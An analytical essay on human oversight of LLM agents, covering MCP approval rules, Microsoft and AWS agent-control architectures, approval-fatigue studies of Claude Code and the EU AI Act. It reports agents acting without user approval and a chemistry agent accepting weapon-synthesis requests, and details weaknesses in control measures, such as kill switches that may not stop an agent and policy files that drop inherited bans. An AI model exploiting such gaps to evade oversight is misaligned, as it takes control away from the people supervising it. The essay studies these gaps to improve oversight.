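MCP's maintainers write that the protocol doesn't "mandate any specific user interaction model". This has helped people use MCP in very different products, and it lets developers improve an approval screen without waiting for a new version of the standard.

Critics can answer that developers often skip optional work. Sampling, for example, was available from the first version, but few clients built it. Approval screens also interrupt people, so an application that asks for approval less often may seem better in a short trial. Practice may differ, but the specification gives client developers little reason to do more than their competitors.

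Optional wording can mislead readers too. Zeo (2025) praised MCP's designers for having "mandated human oversight as a core requirement", but cited a SHOULD as evidence. In the same post, Zeo complained that the specification gives almost no guidance on what an approval screen should look like or which actions need one. That complaint is fair, and it also applies to the lower-case "must".

A protocol can require oversight even when it can't enforce it. MCP's elicitation rules say that clients MUST provide a decline button, although no message proves that a client has one. A tester can open the application and look for it. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, has since based its own elicitation rules on MCP's and kept this requirement, so a firm rule in one specification can spread to others. Bradner's limits on the word MUST would also allow one for tool calls,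 because a call that could delete a customer database is clearly potentially harmful.

A narrower requirement would meet most of the practical objections. MCP could state that every host MUST let its user turn on approval for any tool, and let the user or their employer decide when to use it. Overnight jobs could still run, and nobody would have to approve weather lookups. For deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, a server could also require the user's signed approval, given on a screen outside the agent's control, as AP2 does for payments. This would take more work to build, and most tool calls don't need it, but Supabase could then verify that a customer's key had signed the approval for a deletion instead of relying on the client's report.

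## Do published architectures for language model agents include oversight components?

MCP leaves most decisions about approval to application developers, who often start from a published diagram or list of components. The best-known list, from 2023, has no part that lets a person supervise the agent. More recent architectures from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) include oversight, but developers can leave much of it switched off.

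### Planning, memory and tool use

Weng (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, published the list in a blog post about agents driven by large language models. The model is the agent's "brain", and three components support it:

- Planning breaks a large task into steps and reviews past actions for mistakes.
- Memory is partly the text that the model can take in at once and partly an outside database that it can search.
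- Tool use lets the model call other software, for example to look up current information or run code.

With these parts, Anna's assistant could plan how to clean up her shop's database, remember how she names test accounts, and delete the accounts that match. Nothing on the list would make it ask her first, let her stop it, or limit which records it can access.

Memory is a little like a log of the agent's actions, but it is for the agent's own use, and the agent may be able to change it. For example, AutoGPT, an early agent program, required its model to save important information to files and gave it a command for deleting files, according to the instructions Weng reprints.

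AutoGPT's model also had to make decisions "without seeking user assistance". The only shutdown command among its 20 commands was one that the model issued when it had finished. But unless the user had chosen a "continuous" mode, AutoGPT showed the user each command and waited for permission to run it. Weng doesn't mention this approval step, so a description of an agent's parts can leave out oversight that the software has.

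Her post does discuss danger. In one experiment she describes, researchers asked a chemistry agent to make known chemical weapons. It accepted 4 of 11 requests, refused 2 on reading the prompt and refused another 5 after a web search. In Weng's account, the only thing that prevented a synthesis attempt was the agent's own refusal. She doesn't add a component to deal with this, and her closing list of limitations covers short context, weak long-term planning and unreliable output. (One of her examples of unreliable output is a model that refuses to follow an instruction.)

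### Two more designs from the same period

Theodore Sumers and colleagues at Princeton proposed Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents, or CoALA, later in 2023. CoALA draws on older work in cognitive science and describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and its decision loop. In the loop, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. A person appears mainly as someone the agent can talk to, and talking is an action the agent may or may not select. A builder could add an approval step between selection and execution, but CoALA has no component for one.

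At Data61, part of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, Qinghua Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote a reference architecture that was closer to deployment. It included guardrails and a "black box recorder" for what the agent does while it runs, so builders who looked for oversight components in late 2023 could find some. Yue Liu and colleagues (2024) followed it with a catalogue of 18 design patterns. In the "human reflection" pattern, the agent collects feedback from people to improve its plan. This is weaker than approval unless the agent also has to wait for the feedback, and designers can choose which patterns to use.

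### Did builders treat the 2023 list as a design?

Weng explains how agents work. She calls AutoGPT and similar programs proof-of-concept demos, and doesn't claim that her list covers everything a company needs before it gives an agent access to customer data. CoALA is likewise a framework for organising research. Leaving oversight out of an explanation of reasoning is a choice of scope. It becomes a problem only if builders treat the explanation as a complete design.

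There is weak evidence that they did. Lecture slides from CUHK-Shenzhen's *Lecture 10* teach Weng's diagram and call it a "famous picture". The Prompt Engineering Guide's *LLM Agents* gives builders the same three modules. Pan (2025), a software engineer, comes closest to treating the list as a production design in *LLM-Powered Autonomous Agents*, writing that genuine agents "require three interlocking subsystems": planning, memory and tool use. Pan counts only 16% of enterprise deployments as true agents, using a test based on planning, acting, observing and adapting, but not on supervision.

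None of these sources shows that a company built an agent from Weng's diagram and left out an approval step because the diagram had none. The three parts are also fairly obvious, so Pan could have come up with them without her.

Microsoft's account of its customers is better evidence of what happened in practice. It says they were "stitching together classifiers, validations, and custom checks" throughout their code, and that teams put rules in prompts, application code and the hooks of whichever framework they used. This suggests that many teams had a working agent before they had a consistent way to control it. Microsoft had an interest in describing this gap because it was introducing a tool to fill it, but its account is plausible.

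The tool provides controls, which Weng's list leaves out, but it doesn't choose an agent's tools or manage its memory, which the list covers. Microsoft describes it as "a controls layer, not an agent framework", so a company that wants both has to combine it with a framework.

### How a gateway checks each tool call

Microsoft released a set of such controls in April 2026, which it described in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit attaches to agents that developers have built with other frameworks. One part, specified in the draft Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), sits between an agent and the MCP servers it uses, much as a firewall sits between an office and the internet. It checks each tool call in this order:

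1. If the tool is on the deny list, the gateway refuses the call.
2. If there is an allow list and the tool isn't on it, the gateway refuses the call.
3. If the tool is on the sensitive list, the gateway runs an approval function that the builder has supplied. If the builder hasn't supplied one, it refuses the call.
4. If the agent has used up its permitted number of calls, the gateway refuses the call.
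5. Otherwise, it forwards the call to the server.

The gateway must record every decision, including the ones that let a call through. It also scans the server's reply for leaked passwords, hidden instructions and similar threats before the agent receives it.

Suppose Anna's developer puts the account deletion tool on the sensitive list. The approval function receives the agent's identifier, the tool's name and its inputs, and could send them to Anna's phone. It then returns "approved", "denied" or "pending", and only "approved" lets the deletion continue. If Anna is at lunch and doesn't respond, her customers' accounts aren't deleted. This check is stronger than an instruction in the prompt because it doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions.

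The gate has weaknesses, though. Like an MCP host, the gateway has no count of the matching accounts, so Anna's phone might not show the number 12,000. The approval function is ordinary code, so her developer could make it count the accounts first. But this also means the approver need not be a person. A function that always returns "approved" fits the specification, just as a script can answer the questions MCP sends to users.

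The required log entry has a field for the approval's status but none for who gave it. If a customer later complained, the log could show that the deletion was approved, but not whether Anna, a colleague or a script approved it. The gateway checks whether the agent has any calls left only after the approval, so it could also refuse a deletion that Anna has approved.

The sensitive list works by tool name, so deleting one account triggers the same approval request as deleting 12,000. A newer part of the toolkit, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, can base the decision on the tool call's inputs. It checks policy at eight points between the agent's startup and shutdown, including before and after every tool call. A policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it, alter it or "escalate" it. An escalated action must go to an approval service, and if there isn't one, the host application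 must block the action. *Interventions*, from the Strands Agents framework, describes a similar control layer that has a "confirm" outcome and that developers have to register for their agents.

### What happens if nobody writes a rule?

The gateway's lists are empty by default, so every tool is available and none needs approval. If Anna's developer installs it without changing the defaults, the gateway allows the deletion of 12,000 accounts and logs it. These defaults fit badly with the gateway's design principle that unknown agents have "no tool access until explicitly granted".

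Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), also a draft, requires the toolkit's policy engine to allow an action if nobody has loaded a policy. A more cautious engine that refused everything until someone loaded one would therefore fail to conform. But if the engine hits an unexpected error while evaluating an action, it must deny that action.

Security guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* instead recommends denying tool calls by default, which it calls the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. Builders using Microsoft's engine can do this by setting the default action to "deny" in a policy, but they have to know to do so.

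Microsoft has a reasonable case for its choice. It wants developers to add the toolkit to existing agents without rewriting them, and they might quickly abandon a tool that blocked everything from the start. But Microsoft itself warns that "Optional security tends to go unadopted", and this applies equally to an approval step that a developer has to switch on.

The engine's setting for human approval is off by default. When it is on, the standard check refuses every tool call and has no step for asking a person. A rule can allow, deny, block or audit an action (allow it but log it for review), but none of these options sends a question to anyone. The "escalate" result in the newer control specification seems to fill this gap.

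A team can also get around company-wide rules. If Anna's company bans deletions in its main policy file, a team can't cancel the ban by writing its own version of the rule, and Microsoft treats this as a security guarantee. But the team's file can declare that it inherits no policies from above, which removes the ban and every other inherited policy. The guarantee therefore depends on who may edit the team's file.

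### A kill switch that may not kill

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) covers permissions and emergency stops. It uses a trust score between 0 and 1 to sort agents into four "rings", an idea from operating systems. An agent with a low or unknown score can only read data. One that scores above 0.60 can take actions it can undo. Permanent actions normally require a score above 0.95 and "consensus", or a temporary promotion with a sponsor's attestation.

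The innermost ring, for administrative actions such as changing the control system's own settings, requires a human engineer to vouch for the operation. This is the clearest mandatory human role in Microsoft's specifications, but it mostly protects the control system. Permanently deleting Anna's customer accounts would require a trusted agent, not a person, unless her developer had labelled the deletion as administrative. Tools behind Microsoft's gateway can also require a "human sponsor", but this requirement is off by default, and none of the six checks the server must run on each call tests for it.

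An operator can trigger the kill switch at any time, and the system can trigger it automatically, for example if an agent tries to act outside its ring. The switch should first try to hand the agent's unfinished steps to a substitute. This makes sense if the agent has malfunctioned, but not if the task itself is wrong. If Anna's administrator stops the agent because it is deleting real customers, the substitute could carry on deleting them.

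The switch then calls a termination function, with a default time limit of five seconds. If nobody has registered one, or if it crashes or times out, the switch records that the agent was not terminated. A conforming implementation must record this result but doesn't have to stop the agent. It must also remove the agent from the kill switch's register after any attempt, even a failed one, so an administrator who tries again may find that the agent is no longer listed. FIPA's 2001 design was firmer, because the platform could destroy an agent that ignored a request to quit.

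### AWS recommends three tiers of review

AWS publishes its architecture as advice. Its guide to agents, the Agentic AI Lens, contains 150 best practices, and AWS's *Appendix A* gives each one a rating for the risk of ignoring it. The central recommendation on approval is AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which sorts actions by their impact and by whether anyone can reverse them:

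- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, such as looking up an order, and the agent simply takes them.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. The agent goes ahead, and an operator knows about it.
- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, such as deleting accounts, and wait for a person.

AWS says a gateway should enforce the tiers before the agent can act. An automatic filter first removes requests that clearly break the rules, so people see only the doubtful ones. Each request should include the agent's reasoning, its earlier steps and an assessment of the impact, where Anna could expect to find the number 12,000. If she doesn't answer in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or end in a safe default. The log should record who decided and why, which Microsoft's gateway doesn't require.

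AWS uses tiers partly because reviewing every action "produces rubber-stamp approvals" (*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*). Yet it gives a "high" risk rating to having human approval and only a "medium" rating to limiting reviewers' mental load, warning reviewers about manipulation, and using several reviewers for critical operations. If rubber-stamping is as likely as AWS thinks, those measures probably deserve the same rating as approval.

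Some of this oversight may be temporary. A conference talk summarised in AWS's *re:Invent 2025* covers designing for "progressively less intervention over time", much like IBM's progression from staff approval to automatic action twenty years earlier.

None of the 150 titles names a control that lets a person stop an agent. The closest are agent containment, automatic spending cutoffs and emergency instructions. The emergency instructions, in AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, help staff do the work by hand after agents have failed. *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations*, an AWS support article, warns that there is no native mechanism to stop a runaway agent that uses resources without producing anything. Staff could presumably withdraw the agent's credentials, which would protect the database, but the agent might keep running.

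Identity is the strongest part of the guide. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* gives each agent an identity separate from any person's. When an agent works for a user, it carries signed information about that user without taking over their account. The log can then show that the agent deleted a record on the user's behalf, and other services can limit the agent to that user's permissions.

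### Five oversight parts compared

The table shows scores for Weng's list and the two vendors' architectures. "Required" means software must have the part to conform to Microsoft's draft specifications, not that a company has to use it. Everything from AWS is a recommendation.

| Part | Weng | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Absent. AutoGPT's prompt has "No user assistance". | Required as a feature, optional in use: "Tool names requiring approval" is an empty list by default. | Recommended for the top tier: "require explicit human approval". |
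| Override or stop | Absent. The model ends its own work with "Task Complete (Shutdown)". | Required, but may fail: "Emergency agent termination mechanism". | No human stop in any title. The nearest is "agent containment". |
| Action log | Absent. Memory lets the agent "retain and recall" information. | Required: "Every gateway decision MUST produce an AuditEntry". | Recommended: audit trails "attribute every action unambiguously". |
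| Agent identity | Absent. The agent is an LLM with "several key components". | Required in each log entry: "Agent that initiated the call". | Recommended: "distinct from human identities". |
| Limits on permissions | Only in AutoGPT's prompt: "Exclusively use the commands listed". | Required for rings, optional at the gateway, where an empty list means "allow all". | Recommended: "the minimum permissions their task requires". |

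Both vendors are firmer about logs and identity than about stopping an agent. A log rarely slows anyone down and works the same way for every customer. An approval step interrupts the work, and stopping an agent reliably requires control over the environment where it runs, which a toolkit that attaches to other companies' frameworks may not have. But logs and identity help mainly after the damage, when Anna could use them to find out exactly which agent had deleted her customer records.

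### Singapore and NIST

Public bodies have started to cover oversight components too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit an agent's tools and access in advance, decide which actions need a person's approval, and check whether that oversight still works over time. Microsoft's gateway can't do this last check because it can't detect whether the approver read a request before approving it. Singapore's framework, however, doesn't define an interface that a tester could check automatically.

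In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it has three pillars:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and US leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols for agents that their communities develop and maintain;
- research on the security and identity of agents.

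The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists human supervision and escalation among the topics in NIST's request for information on agent security, which was open for comments until 9 March. Human oversight is not a separate pillar, however.

A separate concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was open for comment until 2 April. It proposes exploring how organisations could use existing standards to identify agents and to define and enforce their permissions, and it may lead to a demonstration project. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) also treats logging agents' actions as part of the problem. Like MCP's authorization framework, this work covers what Anna's agent is allowed to do but doesn't address whether she wants a permitted action done.

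In these early documents, NIST asked for comments and set no requirements. It also promised to publish research and guidelines in the months after the launch, but it isn't clear which had come out by December 2026. Microsoft didn't wait for them. The contents page of its *Agent Governance Toolkit* lists a document that maps the toolkit to NIST's request for information.

An Internet-Draft on the IETF website would make human escalation compulsory: "An agent cannot opt out; an application cannot suppress it." A separate component would enforce this, so a developer couldn't leave escalation switched off the way they can with Microsoft's approval list. However, anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one appears to be an individual's proposal that the IETF hasn't adopted.

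## Do agent products keep the oversight their specifications recommend?

Oversight varies widely between agent products, and developers leave much of it undocumented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. Twelve were chat applications, 5 worked mainly in a browser and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers relied on public documents and demos up to the end of 2025, and didn't test whether any of the controls worked. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

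| What the public record shows | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations, such as file edits | 3 |
| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 |
| A detailed trace of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
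| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its underlying model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |

A blank entry can mean that an agent lacks a control or that its developer hasn't described it, so the true number of agents with each control could be higher. Many of these products have also changed since 2025.

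A product can have one kind of oversight control and lack others. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, though agents that start automatically can run without it, and there is no documented way to stop an agent. With Perplexity's Comet browser, users can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, which recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls. Staufer and colleagues' totals don't show how many of those 20 follow the recommendation.

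### How supervision changes with experience

The best data on how people use these controls come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the increase may come from people who had always wanted more automation and eventually changed the setting.

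More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm isn't among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have had that effect. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks that need more input. Although their higher interruption rate is good evidence that they follow the work, it only weakly suggests that they would stop a dangerous command in time.

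Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so both figures are probably too high.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of this size that is about 8,000 actions.

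Claude Code also stops on its own to consult its user, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. About 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping to consult the user is useful, but it depends on the model recognising when it should ask.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

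If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision from rejecting a request, since a plan can be safe but not what the user wanted.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

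The reported counts also show how little the human reviewers would have added to the automatic check:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, raising the block rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Treating the human as an independent second safeguard would therefore overestimate the combined protection. The grocery robot's safety calculation has the same problem.

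Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but having none of their own files at risk may have made them less so. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and it didn't report in its announcement how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same study.

An independent experiment found people much more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The participants worked under one of three systems:

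- People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- In the second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%.
- People in the third group wrote rules in advance, and blocked about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them.

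All three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so an agent's users may not notice when their supervision is weak. (The third group's result is less certain than the others because Yan recruited extra people for it alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random.)

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw at most 18 requests, each described in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were for questionable actions. The testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The actions also differed in severity. One of Yan's seven questionable actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group allowed and many travellers would welcome.

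Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Grouping the reviews into ten stages of experience gives a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%.

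The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they had no direct measure of code quality. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The drop in comments fits habituation somewhat better than improved code, but reviewers may also have had less to criticise.

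Poorly designed requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and file systems, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for them to decide, typically because it showed a command without its effect on their files. The reports can't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

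### Which MCP applications can ask the user a question?

Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients* is a community-maintained list of applications and the optional features they support. Of the first 82 in alphabetical order, all support tools but only 12 list elicitation, which lets a server ask the user questions. If the list is accurate, a server connected to any of the other 70 couldn't use elicitation to ask the user to confirm the deletion of 12,000 accounts.

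The 12 applications that support elicitation include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so the share of people who can receive such questions may be much higher than the share of applications. ChatGPT and Claude.ai are listed without elicitation support.

Vendors' own documents show a similar pattern. modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide, compares documentation for five programming tools as of 26 October 2026. The documentation for Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code lists support for elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information, while the pages for Zed and Gemini CLI don't mention it. Claude Code also declared the feature when connected to the guide's test server. However, it answers these requests only in interactive terminal sessions, so a server can't use them to reach someone who has left the agent running unattended.

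Default approval settings are harder to count because the community list has no field for whether an application asks before it runs a tool, or whether it uses the labels that mark tools as read-only or destructive. Some of the list's descriptions do mention approval. LM Studio and Langdock have confirmation screens, and JetBrains Junie asks about each command unless the user has put it on an allowed list. IBM Bob offers automatic approval for trusted tools.

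*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covers 341 clients, but it measured how they communicate and whether they connect to several servers. These sources therefore don't show how many MCP applications ask for approval by default.

### Did the specification or the users change the default?

Elicitation is the clearest case of a feature that was in a specification before it was in products. MCP added it in June 2025, so Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code support it today partly because of the specification, although a vendor may have wanted the feature before MCP specified it.

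Publishing a feature isn't enough to get it adopted, though. Sampling is older than elicitation, but of the five tools in modelcontextprotocol.info's comparison, only VS Code mentions sampling in its documentation.

Claude Code's default approval setting followed its users instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked before every file change and shell command. This was stricter than MCP's recommendation. Many users then found ways to avoid the requests. By mid-2026, Anthropic reports:

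- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval;
- 62% had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands;
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude applications would follow. MCP's recommendation stayed in place throughout, so a change in its wording can't explain the new default. (MCP also applies to only some of these actions, since Claude Code can edit files and run commands without an MCP server.)

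User demand and safety may have motivated Anthropic to remove the prompts, but the company also had a commercial reason to do so, whether or not people had been reading them. Among the business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes, and Anthropic presents longer uninterrupted work as a benefit.

The evidence about liability is thinner. Some browser agents check with the user only before logins and payments, where a mistake would be expensive. Anthropic at first kept auto mode optional for large organisations, which it says gave administrators time to review the change. Both choices would fit a concern about liability, but they could also come from ordinary product design. Neither developer documents nor usage data show a company changing a default because it feared being sued.

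Some products go beyond what MCP recommends. Auto mode ignores users' own rules if they are broad enough to let almost any code run, and it never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Users can only take those actions by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the Index to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where the requests came from.

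### Can fewer prompts mean more oversight?

Auto mode raises the worry that a program now makes decisions that belonged to a person, though arguably the person often wasn't making them. Taken at face value, the experiment's rates mean that a human reviewer would let through about 86 of 100 dangerous commands, compared with 11 for auto mode.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This only weakly supports the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

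Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts most of this reply. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions won't keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of the safety claims. He also points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

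The reply combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a program can catch more dangerous actions than a person who is clicking through requests, which Anthropic's experiment supports fairly well. The second is that people will review more carefully if they get fewer requests. Yan's results don't support this. The group with 10 requests approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group with 18. This difference is the opposite of what the claim would lead us to expect, though Yan didn't test it and it may be due to chance.

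With monitoring, unlike approval, a person may step in too late, such as after an email has gone out. Bainbridge's warning about long, uneventful watching also applies here. Anthropic reports that the longest Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. One of its customers runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews the finished code in the morning. That is sensible for code, which people can test and discard, but would be a bad way to supervise payments.

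The experiment also compared auto mode with a weak form of human review. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode's classifier can look up which changes would be lost, while people often see only the command. A request that said "this will delete 12,000 customer accounts" might do much better than 13.6%, but Anthropic didn't test that.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this argument, but it doesn't count against a narrower requirement to approve irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

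Requiring approval only for irreversible calls would also take little time. If Anna's agent makes 300 tool calls an hour and 0.8% are irreversible, she would get two or three requests an hour and could spend a full minute on each. The irreversible share would be much higher for an agent that mainly writes to customers, since nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering.

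Someone would still have to identify the irreversible actions reliably. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. When a simulated user banned a category such as deletion, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Developers could reduce such errors by labelling their tools accurately and having someone else check the labels, which is less work than reviewing every call.

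## What oversight do laws and formal standards now require by design?

Anthropic could change Claude Code's default because no law required the agent to ask its user anything. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to design those systems so that people can oversee them. The requirement doesn't apply yet, and what it means in practice depends largely on a technical standard that is still a draft.

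### Article 14, clause by clause

Suppose Anna's shop has grown, and she buys a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and emails rejections to those at the bottom. Under the Act, the program's maker is the provider and Anna's company is the deployer.

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires the provider to design the program so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires the oversight measures to match the program's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the program, specify measures for Anna's company to carry out, or do both.

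The fourth paragraph lists what the program must enable its overseers to do. The table paraphrases the European Commission's *Article 14* and applies it to Anna.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice malfunctions | She knows that it handles career breaks badly, and can see that it has rejected everyone since Tuesday. |
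| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The screen warns her that a high rank doesn't prove an applicant is good. |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can find out what a score of 62 means. |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews someone the program rejected. |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops it halfway through a batch, and it shows who has already received an email. |

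None of these clauses requires an approval step. The program may send rejections without Anna's approval as long as she can reverse them later, so Baum and Laux would call this a switch.

Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires human approval before an action. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are probably among the main uses.

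The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole fourth paragraph, so a provider can argue that a simple system needs less. Still, the Act goes further than NATO's rules for control stations, which leave staffing to each air force. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee.

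### When does it start to apply?

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The EU postponed both dates through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

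The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Legislators blamed the change on delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption will probably matter less for software that changes every few weeks, although it gives providers a reason to describe each update as minor.

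Until December 2027, Anna's applicants would have to rely on older law. The EU's data protection regulation already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations draw on that regulation when they plan their oversight.

### From the law to a draft standard

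Article 14 contains no response times, workload limits or pass marks. Providers are supposed to get such details from a harmonised standard, which the EU produces in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write it. Human oversight is one of the topics in the Commission's request, as Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies prepares a draft, and national standards bodies publish it for comment.
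3. The national bodies vote on the final text.
4. The Commission assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step creates a presumption of conformity, and only for the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers. According to *AI regulation, standards and reality* (Smith, 2026), the legal link comes from an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the Act. A provider can comply without following the standard, but it must then make the full case for its compliance itself.

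The provider of a hiring program assesses its own product whether or not it follows a standard, so the main benefit of following one is legal certainty. For biometric systems, following harmonised standards can also spare the provider an assessment by an outside body.

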